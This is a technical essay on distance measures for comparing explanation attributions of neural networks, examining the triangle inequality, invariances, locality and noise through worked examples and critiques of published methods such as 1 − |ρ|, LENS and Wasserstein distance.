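### When the triangle inequality matters

Solo uses clustering to argue for the triangle inequality. Suppose a researcher has trained fifty networks and wants to group them by their explanations. If network X is close to Y, and Y is close to Z, putting all three in one cluster makes sense only if X is also reasonably close to Z. Solo writes that without the inequality, the distance from X to Z could be arbitrarily large.

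For 1 − |ρ| this overstates the problem. Because the root is a pseudometric, squaring its triangle inequality gives

d(x, z) ≤ 2·(d(x, y) + d(y, z)),

so a single detour can understate the direct distance by a factor of two at most. Longer chains are worse, since the factor grows with the number of steps. Take ten attributions, each turned by 10 degrees from the one before. Every step has a Pearson distance of 0.015 and the nine steps together come to 0.14, yet the first and last attributions are uncorrelated and lie at distance 1 (author's arithmetic). A researcher who follows explanations through a series of training checkpoints could add up the small changes and conclude that almost nothing had happened.

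Chen and colleagues compared 1 − |ρ| with its square root for clustering gene-expression data. Both gave similarly accurate clusters, but the root's were more stable when the researchers resampled the data. With the Pearson correlation and a method that builds clusters around central members, the gain in stability was statistically significant in at least 34 of 35 cancer datasets. The root may also make clusters of attributions more stable, but the triangle inequality may not be the cause of the gain. The root also enlarges small distances relative to large ones, which by itself can change the clusters. Methods that use only the order of the distances, such as single-linkage clustering, produce the same groups with either version.

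The triangle inequality also helps in the search for a central model, whose explanations have the smallest total distance to those of the other models. The ideal centre may be an attribution that no trained network produces, so researchers usually pick the best of the networks they have. With a metric, the total distance from that network is at most twice the total from the ideal centre. With 1 − |ρ|, the same argument guarantees only a factor of four. Van Dongen and Enright also point to clustering and search algorithms that save time by using the inequality to skip distance calculations.

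A researcher who reports only the average distance between networks from one training method can use a distance that violates the triangle inequality, because averaging never combines distances along a path. However, taking the square root of the distances to obtain a metric may reverse a comparison of averages. Distances of 0 and 0.64 have a higher mean than 0.30 and 0.30 (0.32 against 0.30), but a lower mean after taking square roots (0.40 against 0.55). Researchers should therefore choose the transformation before seeing the results.

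### Invariance decides what counts as the same explanation

If a distance does not change when every score in one attribution doubles, the original and its double are at distance zero from each other. Such a distance cannot satisfy the identity axiom on raw attributions, which allows distance zero only between identical attributions. Choosing an invariance therefore means deciding which attributions count as the same explanation. One way to satisfy the axiom is to treat those attributions as a single object, as van Dongen and Enright do with a vector and its sign-reversed copy.

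The table shows which changes leave a distance unaffected. The first four changes apply to one of the two attributions, and the last applies to both. Top-k overlap here ranks features by signed score.

| Change | ℓ1, ℓ2 | Cosine | Pearson | Spearman | Absolute Spearman | Top-k overlap | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiply all scores by a positive number | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
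| Add a constant to all scores | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Any change that preserves the order | No | No | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reverse all signs | No | No | No | No | Yes | No | Undefined |
| Reorder the features in both | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The best reason for ignoring magnitude is that scores often have no common unit, as the data scientists interviewed by Krishna and colleagues said of LIME and SHAP. The problem can arise even with one explainer. Doubling the weights and biases of a classifier's last layer doubles the raw class scores and their gradients but doesn't change the predicted class of any input. *Distance-based classifiers as potential diagnostic and prediction tools for human diseases*, a study of gene expression, justifies a correlation distance in the same way, because the absolute values depend on an arbitrary normalization.

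This argument supports ignoring scale, but ranks discard far more than scale. Consider three attributions that each sum to 100:

E = (97, 1.5, 1, 0.5)

F = (28, 26, 24, 22)

G = (22, 24, 26, 28)

In E, one feature has nearly all the importance, while F and G spread it almost evenly. The ℓ1 distance is 138 between E and F but only 16 between F and G. The plain Spearman distance is 0 between E and F, but between F and G it is 2, its maximum. With the absolute value, all three pairwise distances are 0. The cosine distance also ignores units, but it is 0.43 between E and F and 0.02 between F and G (author's arithmetic).

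Near-ties of this kind are common. Burger and colleagues observe that when there is no limit on the number of features LIME can use, it gives many of them a weight of about zero, effectively treating them as irrelevant. The order of these features is then largely accidental, but a plain rank correlation counts it as much as the order of the important ones. For comparing two models with the same explainer, a distance that ignores scale but preserves proportions seems the better default. Ranks are easier to defend for comparing explainers such as LIME and SHAP, whose scores differ in more than scale.

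Ignoring a reversal of all signs is harder to justify. It makes sense if two studies of a yes-or-no classifier explain opposite classes, because SHAP values for the probability of "no" are the negatives of those for "yes". But a researcher can explain the same class in both studies, and then a reversed attribution is a real disagreement.

Invariance to reordering is harmless for a table, where the order of the columns is arbitrary, but not for an image.

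Correlations are also undefined when an attribution gives every feature the same value, a case the axioms don't cover. Grad-CAM returns such an attribution whenever its weighted sum of activation maps is negative everywhere, so a study that uses correlations needs a rule for these cases.

### Axioms for distances between rankings

Mathematicians have tried to derive a distance from requirements instead of testing formulas one by one. In 1962 John Kemeny and Laurie Snell did this for preference rankings, such as those of committee members. They set four requirements. The distance must be a metric, and the distance from ranking A to ranking C must equal the distance from A to B plus the distance from B to C exactly when B lies between A and C. Renaming the ranked objects must not change the distance. If two rankings differ only within one consecutive stretch, the distance must depend only on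 that stretch. The smallest positive distance must be 1.

Only one function meets all these conditions. It adds 2 for every pair that the rankings put in opposite orders and 1 for every pair that only one ranking ties. Without ties, this is twice the number of reversed pairs, so it orders comparisons as Kendall's τ does.

Two of the conditions are doubtful for attributions. One makes the distance depend only on the stretch where the rankings differ, so swapping the two most important pixels of an image gives the same distance as swapping the two least important, although users care most about the top. The other requires that renaming features leave the distance unchanged, so the distance cannot reflect where pixels are in the image. The uniqueness result is therefore a good argument for Kendall's τ only where every place in the ranking matters equally and the features have no spatial arrangement.

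Later research on search-engine results relaxed these conditions by adding weights for elements, for positions and for the similarity of elements. With element weights wᵢ and dissimilarities Dᵢⱼ, a reversed pair adds

wᵢ·wⱼ·Dᵢⱼ

instead of 1, and position weights make a swap near the top cost more than one near the bottom. A low D makes it cheap to exchange two near-duplicates, such as a person's height in inches and in centimetres. As long as w and D are fixed in advance and non-negative, the triangle inequality survives, because it holds for each pair of features separately. If the weights come from the scores of the two attributions under comparison, they change from pair to pair and this guarantee is lost.

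This research also requires that distances meant to capture the same effect broadly agree. Kendall's count of reversed pairs and Spearman's footrule do, since the footrule always lies between one and two times the count. The measures that Burger and colleagues compare agree much less. For two explanations of a text about heartburn, both with "heartburn" as the top word, the similarity was 0.10 by their Kendall measure, 0.50 by the footrule, 0.72 by Jaccard and 0.90 by a weighted Jaccard. Part of this spread comes from the formula they print for Kendall's measure, which counts the positions where the two lists have different words rather than counting reversed pairs. One insertion near the top can therefore make almost every position count as a mismatch.

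Lists of only the top k features need separate treatment because two lists may have few members in common. *Comparing Top k Lists* (Fagin, Kumar and Sivakumar, 2003) studies several distances for them. One adapts Kendall's count by assuming that a listed feature ranks above any unlisted one, with an adjustable penalty for pairs whose order remains unknown. This distance can violate the triangle inequality. With a penalty of zero and the top-2 lists (1, 2), (1, 3) and (3, 4), the distance is 1 from the first list to the second, 2 from the second to the third, and 4 from the first to the third. The footrule satisfies the inequality if every unlisted feature gets place k + 1, because it is then an ℓ1 distance between vectors of places.

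Fagin and colleagues show that their non-metric distances are "almost" metrics in two senses, which they prove equivalent. First, the direct distance between two points is at most a constant times the length of any path between them, and the same constant holds for any number of intermediate points. Second, each distance lies between two constant multiples of a true metric. They also obtain fast algorithms with constant-factor approximation guarantees, so an almost-metric can be good enough in practice. The Pearson version of 1 − |ρ| is not an almost-metric, because its factor grows with the number of intermediate points.

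### Recent methods that leave the distance open

Some recent work on attributions states its requirements in terms of a distance that the user chooses. Hill, Bone and colleagues (2025), in *Axiomatic Explainer Globalness via Optimal Transport*, measure how varied an explainer's attributions are across a dataset. An explainer that returns the same attribution for every input is fully global. Their score, Wasserstein Globalness, is the Wasserstein distance between the centred distribution of attributions and a uniform one. The transport moves whole attributions rather than importance within one map, and the user's distance d measures how far each attribution moves.

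One of the six axioms for the score requires it to stay the same under any transformation of the attributions that preserves all pairwise distances, and to change under at least some others. With ℓ2, the default distance, shifting or reflecting an artificial set of one-dimensional attributions left the score at 0.43, while taking absolute values raised it to 0.60. Entropy, a standard measure of spread, stayed at 2.09 throughout. With Kendall's distance, the score depends only on rankings, so rescaling does not change it.

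The choice of d thus determines what the score can detect, and Hill and colleagues call this choice an open area of research. They cite a permutation of features as a transformation that changes distances, but it leaves ℓ2 distances unchanged. Their proof concerns a different operation, which permutes the attributions themselves. They also use the triangle inequality to bound the error from a finite sample, so the bound is not guaranteed when d is 1 − |ρ|, which violates that inequality.

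Sengupta, Maharjan and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?*, also leave d open in their Explanation Reliability Index. They average the distance between an attribution and its versions after small changes, call the result the drift Δ, and define

ERI = 1 / (1 + Δ).

Four axioms require attributions to remain stable when the input changes slightly, two features become redundant, the model changes gradually, or the data distribution shifts slightly. The theory assumes that the distance d is a metric or pseudometric, although the experiments may also use cosine or rank distances that are neither.

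A distance can be a metric without satisfying the axiom on distribution shift. The axiom requires the distance between the average attributions before and after the shift to be at most a constant times the size of the shift. This bound follows for a norm such as ℓ2, but not for the angle between attributions. Suppose two inputs have attributions (10, 0) and (0, 1), which become (1, 0) and (0, 10) after a tiny shift. Neither attribution has changed direction, but the average has moved from (5, 0.5) to (0.5, 5), an angle of 79 degrees (author's arithmetic).

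The index also depends on units. With ℓ2 as d, a drift of 0.1 gives an index of 0.91, but multiplying every attribution score by ten lowers the index to 0.5. Sengupta and colleagues report that the order of the explainers barely changed between ℓ2, cosine and Wasserstein distances, with rank correlations of at least 0.92. This is reassuring, but they tested fewer than ten methods, including a random baseline that is easy to rank. The drift values call for more caution, because the one reported for SHAP across checkpoints on an activity-recognition dataset is −0.29, which is impossible for an average of non-negative distances. Sengupta and colleagues also point out that an explainer that always returns the same attribution scores a perfect 1, and this is true whatever d is.

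Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, do commit to a distance, partly because it is a proven metric. They run a randomized explainer such as LIME many times on one input and ask whether the scores of two features overlap. If p and q are the distributions of those scores, the distance is

d(p, q) = 1 − ∫ min(p, q) / ∫ max(p, q),

a continuous form of the Jaccard distance. It compares two features within one explanation, not two explanations. A ranking is k-stable if the top k features are separated by at least a threshold, which Conti and colleagues set at 0.9.

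The method hardly needs d to be a metric, because it only compares distances with a threshold and never adds them. Replacing d with its square and using a threshold of 0.81 would give the same results, although the square can violate the triangle inequality. Being a metric also doesn't prevent a misleading result that Conti and colleagues describe. If two features have the same average score but one varies much more between runs, the distance can approach 1 even though neither feature is more important. For normally distributed scores, their formula exceeds 0.9 once one standard deviation is about twelve times the other (author's arithmetic), and the method then certifies an order that does not exist.

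## Locality: nearby explanations should count as close

Locality requires a distance to be smaller when two explanations highlight nearby features than when they highlight features far apart. If one network relies on a panda's left eye and another on the fur just beside it, most people would call the two explanations nearly the same, but they would not if the second network relied on a bamboo stem at the edge of the picture. The metric axioms do not guarantee locality because they do not depend on where features lie.

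Let φ₀ be a map with one important region, and let φₜ be the same map with that region moved t pixels in a fixed direction. The distance should not fall as the region moves further away:

d(φ₀, φₜ) ≤ d(φ₀, φᵤ) whenever t < u.

The distance should not fall as the highlighted region moves farther away, and ideally it should rise, which replaces ≤ by <. The weak version excludes very little. A function that returns 0 for identical maps and 1 for all other pairs satisfies it, and is even a metric, although it ignores position. The strict version may be too demanding, since ten more pixels hardly matter once the region has left the object. Fel and colleagues also require a low distance between two explanations that differ but lie close together in the image.

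### A spot that moves across an image

In their spatial correlation test, Fel and colleagues use artificial masks of 32 by 32 pixels. Each mask contains one point of interest, which moves from the left corner to the right corner over 100 interpolated masks. They measure the distance from the first mask to each of the others and expect it to grow monotonically. They report that all six of their candidate distances passed. *Sparks of Explainability* repeats the test and its result almost word for word. Neither text states how wide the point of interest is or whether its edges are hard or soft, and the result depends on both.

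In a strip of ten pixels, one mask marks only the leftmost pixel and a second mask marks only a pixel further right. Whether the two marked pixels are one place apart or nine, the ℓ1 distance between the masks is 2, the ℓ2 distance is 1.41, the Dice distance is 1, and 1 − |ρ| is 0.89, since the Spearman correlation ρ is always −1/9. The Wasserstein distance grows from 1 to 9 (author's arithmetic). The other four compare each pixel only with the pixel in the same place, so they stay constant once the marked spots no longer overlap. An SSIM-based distance with the usual sliding window also grows, but only until the spots are a window's width apart.

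The next table (author's arithmetic) uses a wider spot on the same strip, four pixels across, so that the other distances have something to measure.

| Distance from the first mask | Moved by 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| ℓ2 | 1.41 | 2.00 | 2.45 | 2.83 | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| 1 − Dice | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 − Spearman | 0.42 | 0.83 | 1.25 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 1.67 |
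| 1 − absolute Spearman | 0.42 | 0.83 | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

In most rows, the distance rises until the spot has left its starting place and then stays level, which satisfies the weak version but not the strict one. The distance that Fel and colleagues adopted, 1 − |ρ|, violates even the weak version, because under it a spot that has moved four places is closer to the start than one that has moved two.

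The reason is easy to see from a formula. If a hard-edged spot covers a share p of all pixels, and a share o of the spot still overlaps its starting place, then

ρ = (o − p) / (1 − p).

The correlation reaches zero when o equals p. After that it is negative, so taking its absolute value makes growing disagreement look like agreement. The smallest example has four pixels and the masks (1, 1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). Under the distance 1 − |ρ|, the first mask is 1 away from the second and 0 away from the third. Without the absolute value, the distances are 1 and 2.

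Whether 1 − |ρ| passes depends partly on the size of the spot. On the 32 by 32 image, three square spots moving along the upper edge give different results (author's arithmetic). For a spot 4 pixels wide, 1 − |ρ| rises to 0.98 within four pixels of movement and stays there for the remaining 24. For a spot 16 pixels wide, it reaches 1 after 12 pixels and then falls to 0.67. For a spot 20 pixels wide, it rises throughout, because the spot can move only 12 pixels and still overlaps its starting position at the end.

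Softening the spot's edges doesn't help. Suppose that on a strip of five pixels, importance halves with every step from the spot's centre. The map is (16, 8, 4, 2, 1) when the centre is at the left end and (1, 2, 4, 8, 16) when it is at the right end. These maps are exact reversals, so as the centre moves from left to right, 1 − |ρ| from the first map goes through 0, 0.18, 1, 0.18 and 0. A narrower spot gives the same values because ρ depends only on the order of the scores. On a square image the reversal is only partial, and it is strongest if the spot crosses diagonally.

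The captions in both works describe the masks as interpolations between a first and a last image, which could also mean that each mask is a blend of the two, with one spot fading out as the other fades in. The ℓ1 distance would then grow steadily even for a single pixel, and the test would not concern displacement. Fel and colleagues probably did not blend the images, since the main text describes a moving point, but anyone who repeats the test has to choose between moving the point and blending the images.

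The Wasserstein distance meets the strict version in all these examples. But it has a weakness: it multiplies the amount of importance moved by how far it moves. Moving all the importance by 5 pixels gives the same result as moving 5 per cent of it by 100 pixels, so a few stray scores at the border of an image can count as much as a real shift of the main region.

*A novel approach to generate datasets with XAI ground truth* (2023), a benchmark of image explanations with known correct answers, uses both the transport distance and the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Its transport formula has an extra term for maps with different totals, which counts the surplus as if it had to move the greatest distance in the image. This term is zero if both maps are probability distributions, as they are meant to be in this benchmark.

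### Matching pixels within a window

The Wasserstein distance is expensive on large maps, and most researchers who study attacks on explanations use top-k overlap instead. Kamath, Mittal and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness of Model Attributions*, keep top-k overlap but make it tolerant of small shifts. They observe that it penalizes a shift of one or two pixels so heavily that random noise in the input can look as harmful to an explanation as a deliberate attack. Their measures, which they call LENS for "locality-sensitive", work as follows:

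1. Find the k highest-scored pixels in each map. Call the two sets S and T.
2. Place a window of (2w + 1) by (2w + 1) pixels around every pixel in T. Call the area that these windows cover N(T).
3. Count the pixels of S that lie in N(T) and divide by k. This share is the LENS precision.
4. Exchange S and T and repeat. This share is the LENS recall.

With w = 0 the window is a single pixel, and both shares equal the ordinary top-k overlap. The corresponding distance adds up the two shares of unmatched pixels:

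d = |S \ N(T)| / k + |T \ N(S)| / k.

Precision and recall are both necessary because one pixel can match many. Suppose S is a block of 3 by 3 pixels, while T contains the centre of that block and eight pixels far away. With w = 1, all nine pixels of S lie in the window around the centre, so precision is 1, but recall is only 1/9. The Wasserstein distance does not have this problem because it moves each unit of importance only once. Kamath and colleagues nevertheless report only precision in some experiments and only recall in others.

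They prove two bounds. First, widening the window never raises d, and d never exceeds the number of pixels that belong to only one of the two sets, divided by k. This is because each set lies inside its own windows, so a larger window can only add matches. The second bound concerns a combined distance, which sums d over all k and w with weights that shrink as k and w grow. This combined distance never exceeds the same weighted sum of the set differences, and that sum is a bounded metric.

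The proof shows that the new distance is bounded above by a metric, but with a fixed window the distance is not itself a metric. For example, let k = 1 and w = 1, and consider three explanations whose top pixels are at positions 1, 2 and 3 of a strip. The distance is 0 from the first to the second and from the second to the third, but 2 from the first to the third. This violates the triangle inequality, and relaxing the inequality by a constant factor does not help because the first two distances sum to 0.

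In the same example, a fixed window gives two single pixels a distance of zero if their displacement is within the window and the maximum distance otherwise, so it satisfies only the weak version of locality. The combined distance does better because it rises with each additional pixel of displacement, though by less each time. With weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on for w = 0, 1, 2, and so on, it is 1 at a displacement of one pixel, 1.5 at two and 1.75 at three (author's arithmetic). This seems a sensible compromise for images, but Kamath and colleagues use fixed windows in their experiments.

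They also propose a different way to choose the top pixels, because the highest scores in many maps cluster in one small area even though the image has several important parts. Their method, top-k-div, selects the highest-scored pixel, excludes the window around it, and repeats with the remaining pixels until it has k. They state that this greedy procedure finds the set with the greatest total importance among all sets of k pixels in which no pixel lies in another's window, because such sets form a matroid (a structure in which greedy choices are always optimal).

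That claim is wrong. On a strip with scores (5, 6, 5, 0, 0), k = 2 and w = 1, the procedure takes the 6, excludes both neighbours and can then add only a 0, for a total of 6. The two pixels that score 5 are two places apart, so choosing both is allowed and gives a total of 10. Top-k-div is still a practical way to spread out the selection, but it doesn't guarantee the highest total.

### What the windowed measures found

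Kamath and colleagues test their measures with random image perturbations and the attacks of Ghorbani and colleagues. On MNIST (handwritten digits) and Fashion-MNIST (items of clothing), they compare the top 100 pixels of Integrated Gradients maps before and after an attack on the highest-scored pixels. Top-k overlap falls to about 0.40, but LENS precision stays above 0.90 with a window of only 3 by 3 pixels. Most top pixels in one map therefore had a top pixel of the other map in the same place or next to it.

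The attack targeted top-k overlap, so it might look weak under another measure only because it wasn't aimed at that measure. Kamath and colleagues checked this by targeting LENS precision instead, and the new attack was weaker than the original even by LENS precision. This is some evidence that LENS precision, a windowed measure, is harder to attack, though they conclude that a strong attack on it may need fundamentally different ideas.

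The ImageNet experiment uses random perturbations and compares an ordinary ResNet-50 with one trained adversarially, that is, on deliberately perturbed images. The explainers are the gradient, Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT, which traces differences in activation from a reference input. The measure uses a window of 7 by 7 pixels, and higher values mean the explanation changed less. It is labelled precision in the caption but recall in the text.

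| Explainer | Training | Top-k overlap | LENS, top k | LENS, top-k-div |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Ordinary | 0.38 | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | Adversarial | 0.17 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| DeepLIFT | Ordinary | 0.29 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| DeepLIFT | Adversarial | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| Integrated Gradients | Ordinary | 0.26 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Integrated Gradients | Adversarial | 0.19 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

The last two rows matter most for comparing models, because the choice of distance alone reverses their order. Integrated Gradients is more stable on the ordinary network by top-k overlap, but more stable on the adversarially trained one by both windowed measures. The differences are small, and I would not base a conclusion about training on them.

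The higher values in the windowed columns are harder to interpret because windows also raise chance agreement. Suppose two maps of 224 by 224 pixels each have 1,000 top pixels scattered at random. Their expected overlap is 0.02, but with windows of 7 by 7 pixels, the expected share of matched pixels is 0.62 (author's arithmetic). Real top pixels often cluster, so their windows overlap and cover less of the image, which lowers chance agreement. Still, a value of 0.71 is much less impressive against a possible chance baseline of 0.62 than against one of 0.02.

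Spreading out the selected pixels makes chance matches more likely. Kamath and colleagues compare the top 1,000 pixels before and after an attack on an image from Flower, a dataset of flower photographs. Top-k overlap is 0.14. With a window of 5 by 5 pixels, recall is 0.40 for the ordinary top pixels and 0.95 for the spread-out ones. But windows of that size around 1,000 random pixels cover about 78 per cent of a 128 by 128 image, the size of the Flower images, and keeping the pixels apart raises the coverage further. Much of the rise to 0.95 could therefore come from coverage rather than agreement. Reports of a windowed score need to include the score for two unrelated maps, computed with the same number of pixels, window size and selection rule.

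Kamath and colleagues also surveyed people, showing them a flower image with two attribution maps, one for the original image and one for a perturbed version, and asking whether the maps were relatable to the image and whether they differed. They count 70 per cent of the answers as agreeing with LENS and 30 per cent as agreeing with top-k overlap. An answer counts for LENS if the participant found the maps the same, found them different but relatable to the image, or preferred the map of the perturbed image. It counts for top-k overlap only if the participant preferred the original map. A participant choosing at random among these four answers would agree with LENS 75 per cent of the time, so the survey is very weak evidence that LENS matches human judgement.

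### Blurring the maps first

A simpler way to obtain locality is to blur both maps and then apply an ordinary distance. Kamath and colleagues do this for rank correlations, replacing each score with the average over its window before computing Spearman's or Kendall's correlation. If each map marks a single pixel, blurring turns the two pixels into patches 2w + 1 pixels wide, which overlap less as they move apart. The ℓ1 distance between the blurred maps therefore rises over the first 2w + 1 pixels of displacement instead of jumping to its maximum.

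Kamath and colleagues prove that this averaging never increases the ℓ2 distance between two maps. Upper bounds on that distance from earlier theory, such as those for the gradients at two neighbouring inputs, therefore remain valid after blurring. But blurring brings maps closer together whether or not they agree, so a smaller distance after blurring does not by itself show that two maps are similar.

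Researchers who predict where people look in images faced this problem earlier. They compare a predicted map with recorded fixations, the points where the eyes come to rest. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (Bylinskii, Judd and colleagues, 2016) analyses eight measures for this comparison. Its data come from 39 observers who viewed each of 300 photographs for two seconds, usually making four to six fixations per photograph. Because fixations are single points, those from two groups of observers never overlap perfectly, even on the same image.

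They turn the points into a map by blurring each one with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is one degree of visual angle, about 35 pixels in their set-up. Without blurring, the cosine similarity between two fixations is zero at any displacement. With blurring, it is 0.78 at 35 pixels, 0.37 at 70 and 0.02 at 140 (author's arithmetic). Blurring thus makes an ordinary measure sensitive to how far apart two fixations are, up to about four standard deviations but not beyond that.

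The transport distance counts nearby explanations as close without a blur, and it doesn't have the blur's limit. Bylinskii and colleagues describe its penalty for misplaced importance as proportional to how far the importance is from the right place. But for benchmarks that don't require probabilistic predictions, they recommend either the Pearson correlation or the normalized scanpath saliency, which is the average standardized score at the fixated points. For probabilistic models, they suggest the Kullback–Leibler divergence or a related measure, information gain. None of these formulas accounts for displacement, so when the comparison uses a blurred fixation map, as the Pearson correlation does, only the blur makes nearby explanations count as close.

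The width of the blur then becomes part of the distance. Bylinskii and colleagues warn that it can affect scores significantly. *Saliency Benchmarking Made Easy* (2017) cites earlier work in which tuning the smoothing and scale of the maps removed much of the disagreement between measures about which model was best. It proposes that a model supply a probability density over fixations, from which researchers derive a separate map for each measure. This works because saliency models have fixations to predict. Attributions usually have no such density, so a researcher who blurs them has to choose the width and should report it.

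Bylinskii and colleagues use a blur width of one degree because that is roughly the size of the fovea, the part of the retina with the sharpest vision, and because it allows for eye tracker errors. For some explainers, the width can be chosen on similar grounds. A Grad-CAM map of 14 by 14 values, enlarged to 448 by 448 pixels, has cells 32 pixels wide, which is a natural width for the blur. For RISE, the width can be based on how far the peaks move between two runs on the same network. The choice is more arbitrary for plain gradients, which have a separate score for every pixel.

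Transport also takes less computation than it first appears when the explainer's resolution is low. It needs a table with one entry for each pairing of a position in one map with a position in the other. For two 14 by 14 maps, the table has 38,416 entries, against about 40 billion once both maps are enlarged to 448 by 448 pixels. If the explainer produced only 196 values, computing the distance at that resolution loses no information. For finer maps, pooling the scores into a 14 by 14 grid hides shifts within a cell.

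### When position is a poor guide

The most serious objection to locality is that nearby pixels can belong to different objects. On a chest X-ray, one network may rely on the edge of a lesion and another on the rib beside it. A comparison that uses a window of 7 by 7 pixels may count the two explanations as a match, although a radiologist would call one right and the other wrong. Distant pixels can also provide the same evidence. A panda's two eyes may do so, but the transport distance is larger when importance moves from the left eye to the right eye than when it moves from the eye to the cheek.

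Part of the reply is that a distance between attributions compares places and not visual properties, as Fel and colleagues themselves caution. But the problem with boundaries has a more direct remedy if the outlines of the objects are available. The cost of transport from pixel i to pixel j need not be the plain distance between them. It can be

cᵢⱼ = distance in pixels + λ if i and j belong to different objects,

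where λ is a fixed penalty. With λ = 20, moving all the importance by 3 pixels costs 3 within the lesion and 23 across its edge. These costs still satisfy the triangle inequality, since they add a metric and a pseudometric, so the resulting transport distance is a metric on maps that sum to 1. The remedy suits comparisons of two models on the same image, where the outlines are the same for both maps. It requires a segmentation, however, and a wrong outline produces wrong distances.

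Locality in this sense does not apply to most tables. In the COMPAS column order above, prior crimes come three places after age. If one model gives all its importance to age and another gives it all to prior crimes, the Wasserstein distance over column positions is 3. Placing the two columns side by side reduces it to 1, although the models have not changed. Locality does apply to columns with a real order, such as twelve monthly payments, where relying on March instead of April is a smaller difference than relying on October instead of April.

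Columns can also be close in content, like a person's height in inches and in centimetres. A transport distance can reflect this if it uses the correlation between two columns to set how far apart they are, much as a ranking distance can use weights to account for similar elements. The distance then depends on the dataset, so two researchers with different samples would get different distances between the same two attributions.

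How close two words are in a text is a poor guide to how similar they are as evidence. In "the ending was not good", shifting importance from "not" to "good" moves it only one word, but may distinguish a model that handles negation from one that ignores it. In a long review that says "boring" in both the first and last lines, shifting importance from one occurrence to the other moves it hundreds of words but changes little. A distance for text may therefore need to use closeness in meaning instead of position, so that a shift from "film" to "movie" adds little to the distance wherever the two words appear.

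## Noise: how a distance should respond to random variation

Part of every attribution is noise. RISE uses random masks, and LIME uses random perturbations. The gradient of a deep network can also change almost at random between two nearly identical images (gradient shattering). The distance between two models' attributions therefore depends on both how much the models differ and how noisy the explainer is.

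"Robustness to noise" can mean either of two requirements, and a distance can meet the first without meeting the second. The first, growth, is that the distance between a map and a copy of it should increase as a researcher adds more noise to the copy. The second, tolerance, is that a little noise should not make two maps look unrelated if they agree on the important features.

### Growth with added noise

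Fel and colleagues test only whether the distance increases with the amount of noise. They add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel of an image and measure the distance between the noisy copy and the original, repeating this 50 times at each value of σ. All six of their candidate distances passed, although SSIM and ℓ2 varied more between repetitions than the other four.

Norms pass this test by construction. Subtracting the original φ from the noisy copy φ + ε leaves only the noise, and each of its d squared entries has an expected value of σ². Therefore

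E‖(φ + ε) − φ‖² = dσ²,

whatever the map looks like. The expected ℓ1 distance is likewise about 0.8·dσ. The higher variance of ℓ2 is not a good reason to prefer ℓ1 either. Relative to its mean, the ℓ2 distance varies by about 0.71/√d between repetitions and the ℓ1 distance by about 0.76/√d (author's arithmetic). On an image of 32 by 32 pixels, that is 2.2 and 2.4 per cent. The difference that Fel and colleagues saw may come from the scale on which they compared the two.

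Correlation-based distances also pass this test easily. If the scores in the original map have standard deviation s, their Pearson correlation with the noisy copy is about s/√(s² + σ²), which falls steadily towards zero as σ grows and never becomes negative. The distances 1 − ρ and 1 − |ρ| therefore behave identically here, so the noise test cannot reveal the flaw in taking the absolute value, which a moving spot does reveal.

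The table shows that requiring a distance to grow with noise is a weak requirement. In the clean map, the pixels in a spot covering 1 per cent of the image score 1 and the rest score 0. Each entry is the expected distance between this map and its noisy copy (author's arithmetic).

| Distance from the clean map | σ = 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ2, for 1,024 pixels | 0.32 | 3.2 | 16 | 32 | 64 |
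| 1 − Pearson | 0.01 | 0.29 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| 1 − absolute Spearman | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.95 |
| 1 − top-1% overlap | 0 | 0 | 0.68 | 0.91 | 0.97 |

None of the four distances falls as noise increases, so all four would pass a test for growth. But the Spearman distance jumps from 0 to 0.83 with the slightest noise, while the spot is still perfectly visible. In the clean map, 99 per cent of the pixels tie for the lowest rank, and any noise breaks the tie and ranks them in random order. For a spot covering a share p of the map, the Spearman correlation immediately drops to √(3p(1 − p)).

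### When slight noise hides a real agreement

The attributions of two models are both noisy, which makes the problem worse. Suppose two large maps agree completely on the top share p of the features, including their order, and order all the others at random. The Spearman correlation follows in four steps (author's derivation):

1. Rescale the ranks to run from 0 for the lowest feature to 1 for the highest. They are then evenly spread, with mean 1/2 and variance 1/12, so ρ is 12 times the covariance of the two sets of ranks.
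2. The top features have an average rank of 1 − p/2, which is (1 − p)/2 above the mean. The others have an average rank of (1 − p)/2, which is p/2 below it.
3. Both maps have the same top group, so the gap between the groups contributes p·((1 − p)/2)² + (1 − p)·(p/2)² to the covariance. This simplifies to p(1 − p)/4.
4. The random order of the other features contributes nothing on average. The agreement on order within the top group contributes p³/12.

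Multiplying by 12 gives

ρ = 3p(1 − p) + p³,

where the last term is negligible for small p. At p = 1 per cent, ρ is about 0.03. Two maps of 224 by 224 pixels could agree on all of the 502 most important pixels and still be at a Spearman distance of 0.97. The correlation rises to 0.27 at p = 10 per cent and to 0.58 at 25 per cent. Kendall's τ is no better, since the same argument gives 1 − (1 − p)², or 0.02 at 1 per cent.

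Distances that use score size give a very different result. If the same 1 per cent of features score about 1 in both maps and the rest have independent scores between 0 and 0.1, the Pearson correlation is 0.92, the cosine is 0.94 and the top-1% overlap is 1 (author's arithmetic).

This weakness matters only if the order of the unimportant features is random. Grad-CAM maps are smooth, so the ranking of their low scores follows gradual changes across the image that two networks may well share. For plain gradients, most of the low ranks are probably noise.

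*DifFRACT* (2026), which traces how features inside an image-generating model influence one another, provides some evidence of this effect. It compares the influence it predicts for each pair of features with the change it measures. For features that process text, the median Pearson correlation was 0.76 but the median Spearman correlation was only 0.56. For image features the two were closer, at 0.78 and 0.69. In the text case, predictions and measurements agreed well for the strongest influences, but pairs with similar weak predictions differed by up to a factor of ten in their measured effect, so noise determined their order.

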